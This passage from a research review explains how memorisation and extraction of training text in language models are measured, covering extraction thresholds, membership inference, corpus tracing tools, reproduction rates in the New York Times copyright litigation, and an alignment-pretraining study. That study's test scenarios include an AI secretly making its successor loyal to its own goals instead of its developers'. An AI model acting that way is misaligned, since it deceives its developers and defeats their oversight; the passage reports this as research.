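A result is statistically significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A real effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger than that, or 2.80 in total, to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result. This is the minimum detectable effect, and it equals 0.17 nats per token if the standard error is 0.06. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests raises the significance threshold from 1.96 to 4.56 standard errors and the minimum detectable effect to 0.32 nats. Training four times as many models would halve the standard error and lower the minimum to about 0.16 nats.

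A negative result is weak evidence against effects smaller than this minimum, which is why Speck and Shepard's null result for the drummer passage was inconclusive. Confidence intervals show the same limitation. Cooper and colleagues compared memorisation of Wikipedia passages in the 13-billion- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, both models had memorised about 3.7% of the passages. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was −0.31 to 0.35 percentage points, so the models could still differ by a few tenths of a point. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the larger model had clearly memorised more, by 3.4 points.

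### Why researchers use 50 tokens

Researchers generally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as evidence of extraction (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026, *How much more extraction risk do we find*). Some studies use 32 tokens.

Cooper and colleagues tested the convention on the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model, whose training data are public. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data end, and 5,000 from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding continued it exactly:

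| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | Unseen passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 65% | 58% |
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.02% |

At 10 tokens, the model reproduced unseen passages about 24% as often as training passages. Without the unseen passages as a control, a researcher would have attributed the entire 7.54% reproduction rate for training passages to memorisation, although about a quarter of it would be expected without any.

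The 50-token convention holds up well in this test. At that length, 37 training passages matched and only one unseen passage did. The unseen passage turned out to contain text from before 2024, so there may have been no real false positives. Even so, finding none among 5,000 passages is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.06%, in which case about 8% of the 37 matches would be false.

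There is nothing special about 50 tokens, however. Length matters because long passages are usually hard to guess, but some are easy. In an informal check, Llama 3.1 70B gave a high probability to "I love you" repeated over and over, which would be poor evidence of memorisation at any length. The secret codes that Fan and colleagues planted were only 13 tokens long, but the chance of guessing one is about 1 in 18 quintillion.

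Comparing the probabilities a model gives to training text with those it gives to text it hasn't seen helps show how high a probability must be to count as evidence of memorisation. To keep the false-positive rate to about 0.1%, Cooper and colleagues had to set the threshold for 10-token continuations at 0.95, because the model predicted some unseen ones almost perfectly. For 50-token continuations, a probability of 0.0000089 was enough. After subtracting the expected false positives, they found memorisation in 1.06% of the training passages using the short continuations and 2.64% using the long ones, even though the model reproduced fewer of the long ones exactly.

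The result is sensitive to mistakes in the controls. Twelve of the 5,000 control passages, which were supposed to be unseen, contained older text. At the strictest possible false-positive rate, 0.02%, removing those twelve raised the estimate from 0.44% to 3.06%. Such mistakes make the test too cautious. Controls that are harder to predict than the tested passages would have the opposite effect.

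A dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) also concerns the length of a match. The study reported that fine-tuning lets users extract large parts of copyrighted books. Its main measure counts every run of five or more words that an output shares with a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls the procedure invalid. Matches this short can occur without memorisation, and each prompt contained a detailed plot summary, which could supply names and phrases. The study discarded five-word runs that also appeared in the prompt, but a model could still form new runs from the summary's words.

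The study did not test its procedure on books the models had not seen, so Cooper is right that its figures cannot be taken as measures of how much text the models memorised. The models may still have memorised the books. Running the same procedure on books published after the models were trained would measure its false-positive rate.

### Probabilistic extraction

Greedy decoding gives a yes-or-no answer for each passage. Hayes and colleagues instead call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if sampling n continuations of its opening has a probability of at least p of producing the passage at least once. If each sample has a 0.001 probability of producing the passage, a user needs 693 samples for an even chance of obtaining it and 2,995 for a 95% chance.

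Hayes and colleagues deliberately do not recommend values for n and p. A developer might accept a stock phrase appearing in one sample out of ten, but not a patient's phone number appearing in one out of a million. A chatbot's operator can also limit how many samples each user draws.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) uses a fixed threshold. It counts a passage as extractable if the model has a probability of at least 0.001 of generating it when sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. This threshold is stricter for longer passages. To reach it, each correct token must typically have a probability of 0.87 in a 50-token passage, 0.81 in a 32-token passage, and only 0.50 in a 10-token passage.

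Cooper and colleagues propose two conditions for calling a passage "extractably memorised". The model must be more likely to produce it than comparable unseen text, and a user must be almost certain to obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. They illustrate the second condition with a 95% chance of obtaining the passage within 100,000 samples, which requires a probability of about 0.00003 per sample.

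They applied both conditions to Llama 3.1 70B's memorisation of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*. As a control they used Brown's 2025 novel *The Secret of Secrets*, which was published after the model was trained. They removed passages from the control that quoted older text, then set the threshold just above the probability of the most probable remaining passage. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was also extractable within 100,000 samples. A report could truthfully give either figure, so a percentage means little unless the condition used is stated with it.

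The higher figure does not depend much on the threshold. When Cooper and colleagues made the threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of the book still passed. The method can also give a negative result. It found almost no memorisation of Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct*, which was in the training data too. But this kind of test has no false-positive rate, because the overlapping passages of a single control novel are not independent samples from a larger population.

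### Allowing small differences

An exact-match test rejects a passage that differs by a single punctuation mark. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues give an example from *The Great Gatsby*, using Llama 1 13B. The model's greedy continuation failed the test because it ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. That continuation had a probability of 0.148, compared with 0.143 for the exact text and 0.067 for a version with two differences. Together, the three have a probability of 0.358, two and a half times that of the exact text alone.

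A near-verbatim test counts every continuation within a stated number of edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. There are far too many of these to score, so the researchers use beam search, which keeps a limited set of the most probable continuations at each step, and add up the probabilities of the near matches it finds. The total is a lower bound because the search misses some near matches.

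For *The Da Vinci Code*, allowing up to five edits in 50 tokens raised the share of the book extractable within 100,000 samples from 12.3% to 18.7%, an increase of about half. With no practical limit on samples, the measured near-verbatim share was 51.5%, lower than the exact share of 68.5%, because the search misses many low-probability continuations. The true near-verbatim share must be at least as high as the exact share, since every exact match is also a near match.

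A looser match also makes it easier for unseen text to pass, so the threshold must be recalculated. For *The Hunger Games*, the threshold rose from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²⁶.

Neither version of the test shows where the model learned a passage. A high probability for a bestseller's sentences could result from training on the book itself, or on reviews, study guides or pirated copies that contain them.

### What counts as being in the training data

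All these tests depend on being able to tell training text from unseen text. Developers usually do this by looking for strings that a text shares with the training data. OpenAI looked for 50 matching characters for GPT-4, and Meta looked for eight matching tokens for Llama 3.

Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, argues that such definitions can fail in two ways. The deletion study by Liu and colleagues found that models can still complete some texts after every exact copy is removed from the training data. Models can also learn a text from corrupted copies that formally do not contain it. The researchers took a sentence about a 100-metre race, randomly switched letters between upper and lower case, and replaced some tokens until the training text shared no run of tokens with the original. After a few updates on this text, a model could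 complete the original sentence.

It is unclear what even a perfect test should report about that sentence. Cooper and colleagues would count near-duplicates as training data, and they object that Liu's team treats ordinary memorisation of near-duplicates as completion of unseen text. Their disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because Liu's team also attributes the completions in the deletion study to near-duplicates or generalisation. Liu's team still considers a completion strong evidence that a text was in the training data.

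The disagreement is therefore mostly about definitions. If a model completes a long, unpredictable passage, that is good evidence that it trained on the passage or something very close to it, but weaker evidence that a particular file was in the corpus. The definition matters less for influence, because the altered sentences clearly changed the model's output whether or not they count as copies.

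### Why membership inference is disputed

Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The test with controls is one version, which compares many texts in one model. In another version, the researcher trains many models, some with the text and some without it, and checks which group the model under investigation resembles.

The best-known attack of this second kind, LiRA, used 256 such models. Ranking 256 scores cannot give a p-value below about 0.4%, so LiRA fits a bell curve to the scores and uses the curve's tail to estimate smaller p-values, which are only as reliable as the fit. The comparison models must also resemble the investigated model in everything except the text, which outsiders can rarely arrange for a commercial model.

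Many evaluations of membership inference have the more basic flaw of comparing texts from before a model's training cutoff with texts from after it. The later texts mention new people, products and events, so a classifier could separate the two groups by subject without using the model. Liu cites studies that found such differences in existing test collections, as well as an argument that membership is inherently blurry for natural language.

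The Wikipedia experiment could have the same problem. If entries from 2024 cover less familiar subjects, they are harder to predict, and the threshold is too low. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that matching is only a best effort. Differences in subject seem unlikely to explain a ratio of 37 to 1 at 50 tokens, but they could explain part of a smaller gap.

Random assignment avoids this problem. The creators of the Pile, the corpus behind the Pythia models, held out a random sample of its documents. Wei (2026), in *Statistically principled measurement of large language models by spiking the training data*, compared the training and held-out documents using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Each document's score was the average log-probability of the 20% of its first 256 tokens that the model predicted worst. Scores were similar for the two groups in every part of the corpus. Because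 the split was random, this is good evidence that including a single document had little effect on average, though a few documents could still have had a large effect.

### Planting a random string

An author can also make the random assignment before publishing. Wei describes a test in which a rights holder generates many random strings, picks one at random, such as "MPadd*t6Ex", and inserts it throughout a collection of documents. When a new model comes out, the rights holder measures its loss on all the strings. The losses on the unused strings form the null distribution.

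Suppose there are 1,000 strings and the published one has the lowest loss. If the model never trained on it, each string had the same chance of having the lowest loss, so p is 1/1,000. This p-value is valid however predictable the strings are and however the developer trained the model, because the rights holder randomly chose which string to publish. Testing 50 models would still require a correction for 50 comparisons.

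A valid test can still fail to detect that a model was trained on a string. Its power depends on how far training lowers the loss on that string and how much the losses on the unused strings vary. A string that appears in only one blog post would probably go undetected, like the single copies of book passages in *Hubble*.

A positive result shows that the model trained on text containing the string, though that text might have come from another website that copied the documents. It does not show that the model retained anything else from the collection, or that any of its answers would have been different without the collection.

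Planted texts can provide evidence of influence if researchers measure answers instead of loss. Wei did this with test questions planted in the training data of the *Hubble* models. In simulations where a random selection of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, had appeared in training 64 or 256 times, the uncorrected score was on average 13.1 percentage points higher than that of the matching model trained without the planted questions. This difference measures how much the planted questions as a group changed the answers.

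### The order of the training data

Most developers shuffle their training data, which provides another source of randomness. Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether one model derives from another. In the basic procedure, which co-author Potts describes in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (2026), researchers take texts from the first model's training data and measure the probability that the second model gives to each. They then correlate these probabilities with the order in which the first model trained on the texts.

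The test works because models forget gradually. Potts shows how one exposure to a new text affected a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The model's loss on the text fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 nats within 25 steps, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. The loss of a model that did not train on the text stayed near 2.75. A model therefore tends to give recent texts slightly higher probabilities than it would if it had seen them earlier.

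Measures of exact recall can hide this pattern. The original Pythia paper found that memorised sequences were spread evenly across training, which seemed to suggest that the test would fail. Potts thinks requiring an exact match hid the effect of order.

If the second model is unrelated to the first, its probabilities cannot depend on how the first developer shuffled the data, so every order is equally likely. With five texts, the chance that the order perfectly matches the ranking of probabilities is 1 in 120. With 10,000 texts, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.01, so even a correlation of 0.03 would be strong evidence of a connection. An effect too small to detect in any single text can therefore be clear across thousands.

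According to Potts, the test still works after someone has fine-tuned the second model or averaged its parameters with those of another. One variant needs only text written by the second model. But the p-value is valid only if the training order was random. If a developer put simple texts last, an unrelated model would also give the later texts higher probabilities. A correlation could also mean that both models trained on the same data in the same order, as the Pythia models did, without either deriving from the other.

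The test provides unusually good evidence of one kind of influence, because it shows that the timing of training texts affected the second model's probabilities. It does not identify any text that the model memorised, and it cannot trace an answer to its source.

### Technical and legal thresholds

Passing a technical threshold does not make a passage a copy in the legal sense. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect that under current US law a court will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, which they consider unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases. Under the standard they expect, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ could be memorised without being a copy. An output could also infringe without matching 50 tokens in a row, because infringement does not require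 identical wording. Courts have not settled the question. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, but a British court found the same year that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. US courts had not yet ruled when Lemley and Cooper wrote. Carlini (2025), who led some of the first extraction studies, worries that lawyers on both sides cite work he wrote to study privacy and security.

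## How often training text appears in ordinary output

Most of the experiments so far started from a known training text and tested whether a model had retained it. They cannot show how often people receive training text, because much of what a model has memorised may never come up in conversation. To measure that frequency, researchers collect model outputs and search the training corpus for the same words.

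### Searching trillions of tokens

Reading the whole corpus again for every output would take far too long, so researchers build an index once and reuse it. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a suffix array for this. A suffix is everything from one position in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all suffixes in alphabetical order. For their toy string "aabaca", the order is:

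| Place | Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

All the suffixes that begin with a search term are next to each other in this list. Those that begin with "a" fill places 1 to 4, so "a" occurs four times. To count them, the program only has to find the first and last, which it can do by repeatedly halving the list, about 40 times for a trillion entries.

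The same search also finds partial matches. The term "abb" does not occur in the string, but it would fall between places 3 and 4. One of its two neighbours there must share the longest opening with it. The term shares its first two letters with "abaca" but only its first with "aca", so the longest match is "ab".

A real index works with tokens instead of letters and takes up seven bytes per token. Liu and colleagues needed about 10 terabytes of disk space and two days on one machine to index a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. Counting how often a phrase appeared then took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase was.

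### From matches to highlighted passages

OLMoTrace is a public tool that uses this kind of index to show which parts of an OLMo model's answer occur in its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps for an answer of L tokens:

1. At each position, find the longest span of tokens starting there that occurs verbatim in the corpus. Discard spans that lie inside other spans.
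2. Multiply the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each span, and keep the 0.05 × L spans with the lowest products.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each of these spans, chosen at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping spans into one highlighted passage.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the answer.

The second step favours spans that are long or contain rare words. The frequencies of six tokens that each make up 1% of the corpus multiply to 10⁻¹², while those of three tokens that each make up 0.001% multiply to 10⁻¹⁵, so the shorter span would rank as rarer. In a test on 98 conversations, answers averaged 458 tokens, which means about 23 spans per answer. Searching all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data took about 4.5 seconds.

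Because OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, it can highlight text that no document contains. Suppose an answer contains "the mayor of the town opened the bridge". If one document contains "the mayor of the town" and another contains "of the town opened the bridge", OLMoTrace highlights the whole sentence, even if no document contains it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) presents SimpleTrace, an open-source tool based on the same procedure. SimpleTrace merges two spans only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus. It can also follow a match past the end of a sentence, where OLMoTrace stops, so it does not split code and lists into fragments.

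### What a match leaves open

Exact search misses paraphrases. "Divers will resume the search at first light" and "At dawn the divers will start looking again" report the same thing but share only two words in a row. Small changes are enough to hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many documents share. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source far lower than a method designed for such changes did.

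A match does not show that the matched document caused the output. In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace showed ten documents with the same words. The model might have written this even if any one of the ten had been missing from its training data, and it could have learned the fact from pages that word it differently. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of an answer, or even as evidence for it.

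Corpus search measures reproduction well but is a poor measure of influence, partly because it can miss influential texts. Those that Grosse and colleagues found often shared hardly any wording with the model's answer.

### Everyday requests to chatbots

Most developers of commercial chatbots keep their training data secret. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) therefore searched ten terabytes of web text from before April 2022 as a substitute. They gave 3,696 prompts to 11 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. The prompts covered 15 writing tasks, such as tutorials, travel blogs and film reviews, and none was designed to elicit training text.

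The main measure is the overlap rate, the share of an answer's characters that lie inside a string of at least 50 characters found verbatim in the web snapshot, excluding any part of the string that the prompt already contained. The average ranged from about 7% for a Gemini model to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus.

Fifty characters is eight or nine English words, about a quarter to a third of the usual 50-token requirement. Some matches were distinctive, such as a phrase about the frequency of microwaves that appears on a handful of web pages, while others were stock phrases like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Only about 2.5% of the answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. One of the longest matches was 1,170 characters from a Wikipedia article on black holes. The 15% figure therefore mostly reflects short phrases and is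 not the share of text that the models had memorised.

The rate also depended heavily on the task. Encyclopedia articles had an average overlap of more than 27%, while half of the short stories written for prompts from a Reddit forum had none.

To find out how much overlap to expect from common phrasing, Aerni and colleagues compared the models' answers with human stories, explanations and film reviews that were all newer than the models' training data. The median overlap for the human texts was zero in all three categories. The average for human film reviews was over 7%, largely because of plagiarism. Of the 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 122 copied older reviews or other websites.

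This is good evidence that the models used existing phrases more often than people did, at least for stories and explanations. It is weaker evidence of memorisation, because a model may prefer conventional wording. Aerni and colleagues tested this by asking the models for news articles about events from before and after their knowledge cutoffs. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events, which they attribute to memorisation. But the snapshot contains no reports of the later events, so a model had less chance of matching a phrase about them by accident. The comparison used only 20 prompts for each period.

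The rates that Aerni and colleagues report could be too low or too high. They call the rates lower bounds because the models may have trained on newer or private text that the snapshot lacks. But the developers may also have left out some of the snapshot's pages, and text that matches only those pages may not have been in the training data. A phrase found on many pages, though, was probably in the training data somewhere.

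The rates were similar in two public collections of real conversations with older models. Instructing the models not to copy cut the Llama models' average overlap from about 16% to 6%, but matches of 600 to 700 characters still occurred. All 11 models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

### Models checked against their own training data

Barmina and colleagues tested three models whose training data is public, so they did not need a substitute corpus. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens from Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma trained on another 30 billion tokens, two thirds from the Danish collection Dynaword and one third from Common Pile. The third model is the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, pretrained on Dolma 3.

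Their framework, PropMe, separates what a model can reproduce from what it tends to reproduce. It compares prompts taken from training documents with four kinds of prompt that were not designed to elicit training text. For each of the five settings and four pairings of model and corpus, they generated 10,000 texts of up to 256 tokens, or 200,000 in all, and traced them with SimpleTrace. The table shows how many contained a span of at least 50 tokens from the corpus, not counting text that merely repeated itself:

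| Prompt | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | Olmo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sentence from an unseen source similar to the corpus | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

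The everyday sentences came from Tatoeba, an online collection written by volunteers. To keep training text out of these prompts, the researchers removed every sentence that occurred in the corpus. For Dolma 3, they removed 826 of 2,000 sentences, which shows that finding a short sentence in a large corpus means little.

Even when prompted with training text, the models mostly wrote text from elsewhere. They reproduced the prompted document's actual next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of cases. Checking only for the expected continuation would have missed most of the long matches.

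To compare the settings, Barmina and colleagues define a propensity score. If f_p is the rate of reproduction with ordinary prompts and f_c the rate with training prompts, then:

propensity = f_p / (f_p + f_c)

The score is 0 if the model reproduces nothing with the ordinary prompts, and 0.5 if the two rates are equal. For Olmo 3 and spans of 50 tokens, the score is 0.8/(0.8 + 9.0), or about 0.08, with everyday sentences as prompts, and 41.4/(41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82, with no prompt. The score doesn't measure how common reproduction is, since rates of 0.2% and 0.4% give the same result as 20% and 40%. Barmina and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting both rates with the score.

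Comparing everyday prompts with training prompts can mislead when the measure counts short matches. Given everyday sentences, DFM Decoder scored 0.61 on the share of outputs that occurred in full somewhere in Common Pile, apparently reproducing more than it did with training prompts. But most of these outputs were short, like "Thank you!", and the score fell to 0 when the researchers counted only full matches of at least 50 tokens.

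A 50-token match is more likely to occur by chance here than in the Wikipedia test by Cooper and colleagues, who compared each output with a single continuation. A 256-token output has about 200 places where a 50-token match could start, and SimpleTrace checks each one against the entire corpus. To check for chance matches, Barmina and colleagues traced the prompts, and none matched for more than 49 tokens. However, the prompts averaged fewer than 16 tokens, so most were too short to contain a longer match. Tracing long human texts written after the training data's cutoff date would be a better check.

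### Licences, code and Danish newspapers

The 41.4% for Olmo 3 comes mostly from code-like outputs. A base model with no prompt starts a document at random, and about 82% of Olmo 3's unprompted outputs looked like code. Among the other unprompted outputs, 8.7% contained a long match, compared with 6.3% of the non-code outputs that followed training prompts.

Barmina and colleagues inspected 100 matching outputs for each model and setting, mostly those with the longest matches. In the unprompted outputs, they found mainly coding exercises and code from Olmo 3; licences, code and templated pages from Comma; and formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers from DFM Decoder. This kind of text, often called boilerplate, exists in many copies, so the models could probably have produced it without any one of them, as with the software licence that Copilot offered.

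Boilerplate does not explain all the long matches, since some began with 50 tokens that occurred only once in the corpus. Comma produced such a match in 6.6% of its unprompted outputs and 5.1% of those that followed training prompts. These matches are stronger evidence that a model can reproduce rare text without being asked for it, although the corpus may also contain near-duplicates that a search for exact copies would miss.

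The choice of prompt can greatly affect a comparison between models, as it did for Comma and DFM Decoder, which is Comma after additional training. Without a prompt, the rate of long matches with Common Pile was 17.7% for Comma and 1.9% for DFM Decoder. The rate fell because DFM Decoder wrote mostly in Danish, not because it had lost nearly all the memorised text. Given the same openings of Common Pile documents, Comma produced long matches 13.6% of the time and DFM Decoder 11.4%. The rates for the true continuation were 2.15% and 1.93%, respectively.

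Continued pretraining thus had only a modest effect on what the model could reproduce. This is unsurprising, since the extra training was only 1.5% as long as the original and a third of it used English text from the same corpus. The experiment did not include a version trained on Danish alone, so it cannot show how much repeating the English text helped the model retain what it had memorised.

All three are base models, which few people use directly. Post-training could make reproduction more or less common, so none of these rates should be applied to a chatbot. Of the five settings, everyday sentences are the closest to ordinary use, but a real user might also name a book or an author, which Barmina and colleagues did not test. Aerni and colleagues tested chatbots, but without access to the chatbots' training data. Neither study measured the most useful figure, which is how often an assistant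 reproduces its own training data when people use it normally.

### One set of outputs, three rates

Even a perfect search would not produce a single rate, because the result depends on what one divides by. Suppose that a model writes 1,000 answers of 2,000 characters each. Ten of them contain a 400-character passage from the training data. Eight of the ten passages are the same licence notice, and the other two come from two different news reports. The corpus has a million documents, of which 50,000 contain the notice. With these invented numbers, the rates are:

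| Counted by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 4,000 of 2,000,000 | 0.2% |
| Generations | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Training documents | 50,002 of 1,000,000 | 5% |

All three figures are correct. The first measures how much of the output is copied, the second how often a user receives a copied passage, and the third how much of the corpus reappears at least in part. Duplicates affect the third figure most. If the notice is counted as one text, the model has reproduced three texts, or about 0.0003% of a million. If both news reports come from a publisher with 100 articles in the corpus, the model has reproduced part of 2% of that publisher's articles.

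Developers who publish a memorisation rate usually report the share of sampled training passages that a model reproduces. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gave each model 50 tokens from each sampled passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. The rates were much lower than for earlier Gemma models. Approximate matches, which could differ from the original by up to 10%, were on average about 24 times as common as exact ones. Such rates are useful for comparing models, but they do not predict how often users will see training text, because users rarely type the first 50 tokens of a training document.

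An average over passages or books can also hide a work that a model has memorised almost completely. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) studied 200 books in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel and of George Orwell's *1984*. If a model could reproduce 1% of each of 199 books and 95% of the last one, the average would be about 1.5%, which would describe the collection fairly but be useless to the author of the last book. A report on many works should therefore include the distribution, or at least the highest values.

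### The 0.00012% in the *New York Times* case

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed on 4 September in the lawsuits by the *Times* and other publishers, gives a far lower figure than any of these. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, a rate of 0.00012%. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI repeated the count in a brief of 23 October.

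This rate is consistent with the 7% to 15% that Aerni and colleagues found, because the two were measured differently. Aerni and colleagues counted characters and accepted a match with any web page. OpenAI divided by the number of conversations, most of which probably had nothing to do with news, and counted only articles named in the lawsuits. OpenAI's rate therefore doesn't measure how often other training text appears. Although the rate is low, a billion conversations would still contain about 1,200 instances.

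OpenAI adds that the publishers' own experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The lowest rate would mean less than half an instance in 20 million conversations, so the expert who reported it must have divided by a larger number, perhaps the number of individual messages. According to the brief, the longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words. The 29-word passage would probably be too short to meet the 50-token requirement.

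The publishers dispute the sample. In a July motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the logs they had requested, and redacted the rest so heavily that they were unusable. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. If the allegations are true, the missing conversations could have had a different rate, and no calculation based on the remaining ones can correct for that. Even if the sample is sound, the 95% range for the rate, allowing only for chance, is about 0.00008% to 0.00018%.

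Filtering also complicates the figure, because rates from before and after a filter is added describe different products, even if the underlying model is the same. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in March to hand over 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles.

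OpenAI's expert also tested prompts about 710 of the articles, and none of the more than 68,000 outputs reproduced them. At the rate found in the conversations, the expected number of instances in that many outputs is about 0.08, so finding none neither confirms nor contradicts that rate. If the outputs were independent, the test could rule out only rates above roughly 0.004%.

Deliberate attempts to extract text gave much higher figures, measured as a share of articles. OpenAI says that experts for three groups of publishers used more than 250 million prompts and obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the publishers' articles, averaging less than 4.4% of each affected article. OpenAI stresses that ordinary users would not prompt the models this way, so the result is evidence of memorisation but does not measure how often everyday use reproduces text.

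For books, the company's figure is at most 0.00007% of conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors’ US copyright claims* (2026).

In Microsoft's filings, the rate of matching text depends on whether it is calculated per conversation or per book. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* that the company produced 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot. Only 24 responses shared 30 or more words with one of the authors' books, which is about 0.0003% of the number of conversations. But 10 of the 212 books, or 4.7%, had a match.

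For news, an expert hired by the publishers found that 59,545 conversations, or 0.73% of the Copilot logs examined, shared at least 16 words with the publishers' content. Microsoft says the logs were chosen because they mentioned the publishers' websites, so the rate across all Copilot conversations is probably lower. More importantly, the expert compared the logs with news text that Copilot had retrieved to ground its answers. The model could have copied this text from its prompt without having memorised it.

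Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that by November the judge had accepted 56 briefs from outside parties but had not yet decided whether training on the works was fair use.

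## Effects that carry from one training stage to the next

Researchers measure how text from one training stage affects a model's behaviour after later stages by changing that text, keeping all of those later stages the same, and comparing the resulting models.

### Changing only the earlier text

Suppose that U is the upstream text and C is a control text of the same length. Starting from the same checkpoint, researchers train one copy of a model on U and another on C. Both copies then go through the same later training P, with the same data and settings. Finally, both answer prompts that were in none of the training data. If B is the share of answers that show a certain behaviour, such as refusing a request, then:

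effect of U after P = E[B, trained on U and then P] − E[B, trained on C and then P]

E is the average over repeated training runs. Measuring B both before and after the later training, P, shows how much of the effect survives. If the difference is 30 percentage points before P and 15 afterwards, half of the effect has survived.

This procedure does not depend on the model copying training text. The answer can be a single letter in a multiple-choice test, which is too short to reproduce a memorised passage. Liu, Neubig and Xiong's midtraining experiment used this design but measured loss on Python code instead of a behaviour.

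However, this procedure measures only the combined effect of all the documents in U. If U contains a million documents, removing any one would probably change nothing measurable. Testing one passage would require a control that differs only in that passage. Speck and Shepard did this and had trouble detecting a lasting effect even on the model's loss on that passage, so an effect on answers to other questions would be even harder to detect.

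### Training on text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models behave worse because their training data describe AI systems behaving badly. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary web text, including what people write about AI.
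- **Filtered:** the same kind of text without documents about AI or hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. A list of blocked terms flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, and other web text replaced it.
- **Misalignment:** the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of model-written documents in which AI systems choose a harmful action.
- **Alignment:** the unfiltered text plus 5.5 billion tokens of similar documents in which they choose the safe action.

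The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with a safe and a misaligned option. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each one. The other 1,503 came from textbook chapters and had no documents written for them. Every model answered each question in eight versions, which combined four wordings with both orders of the options.

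All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often they chose the misaligned option. After post-training, the prompt began "You are an AI assistant."

| Model | Article questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, before | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
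| Unfiltered | 45% | 41% | 40% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 31% | 22% | 26% |
| Misalignment | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Alignment | 9% | 12% | 6% | 10% |

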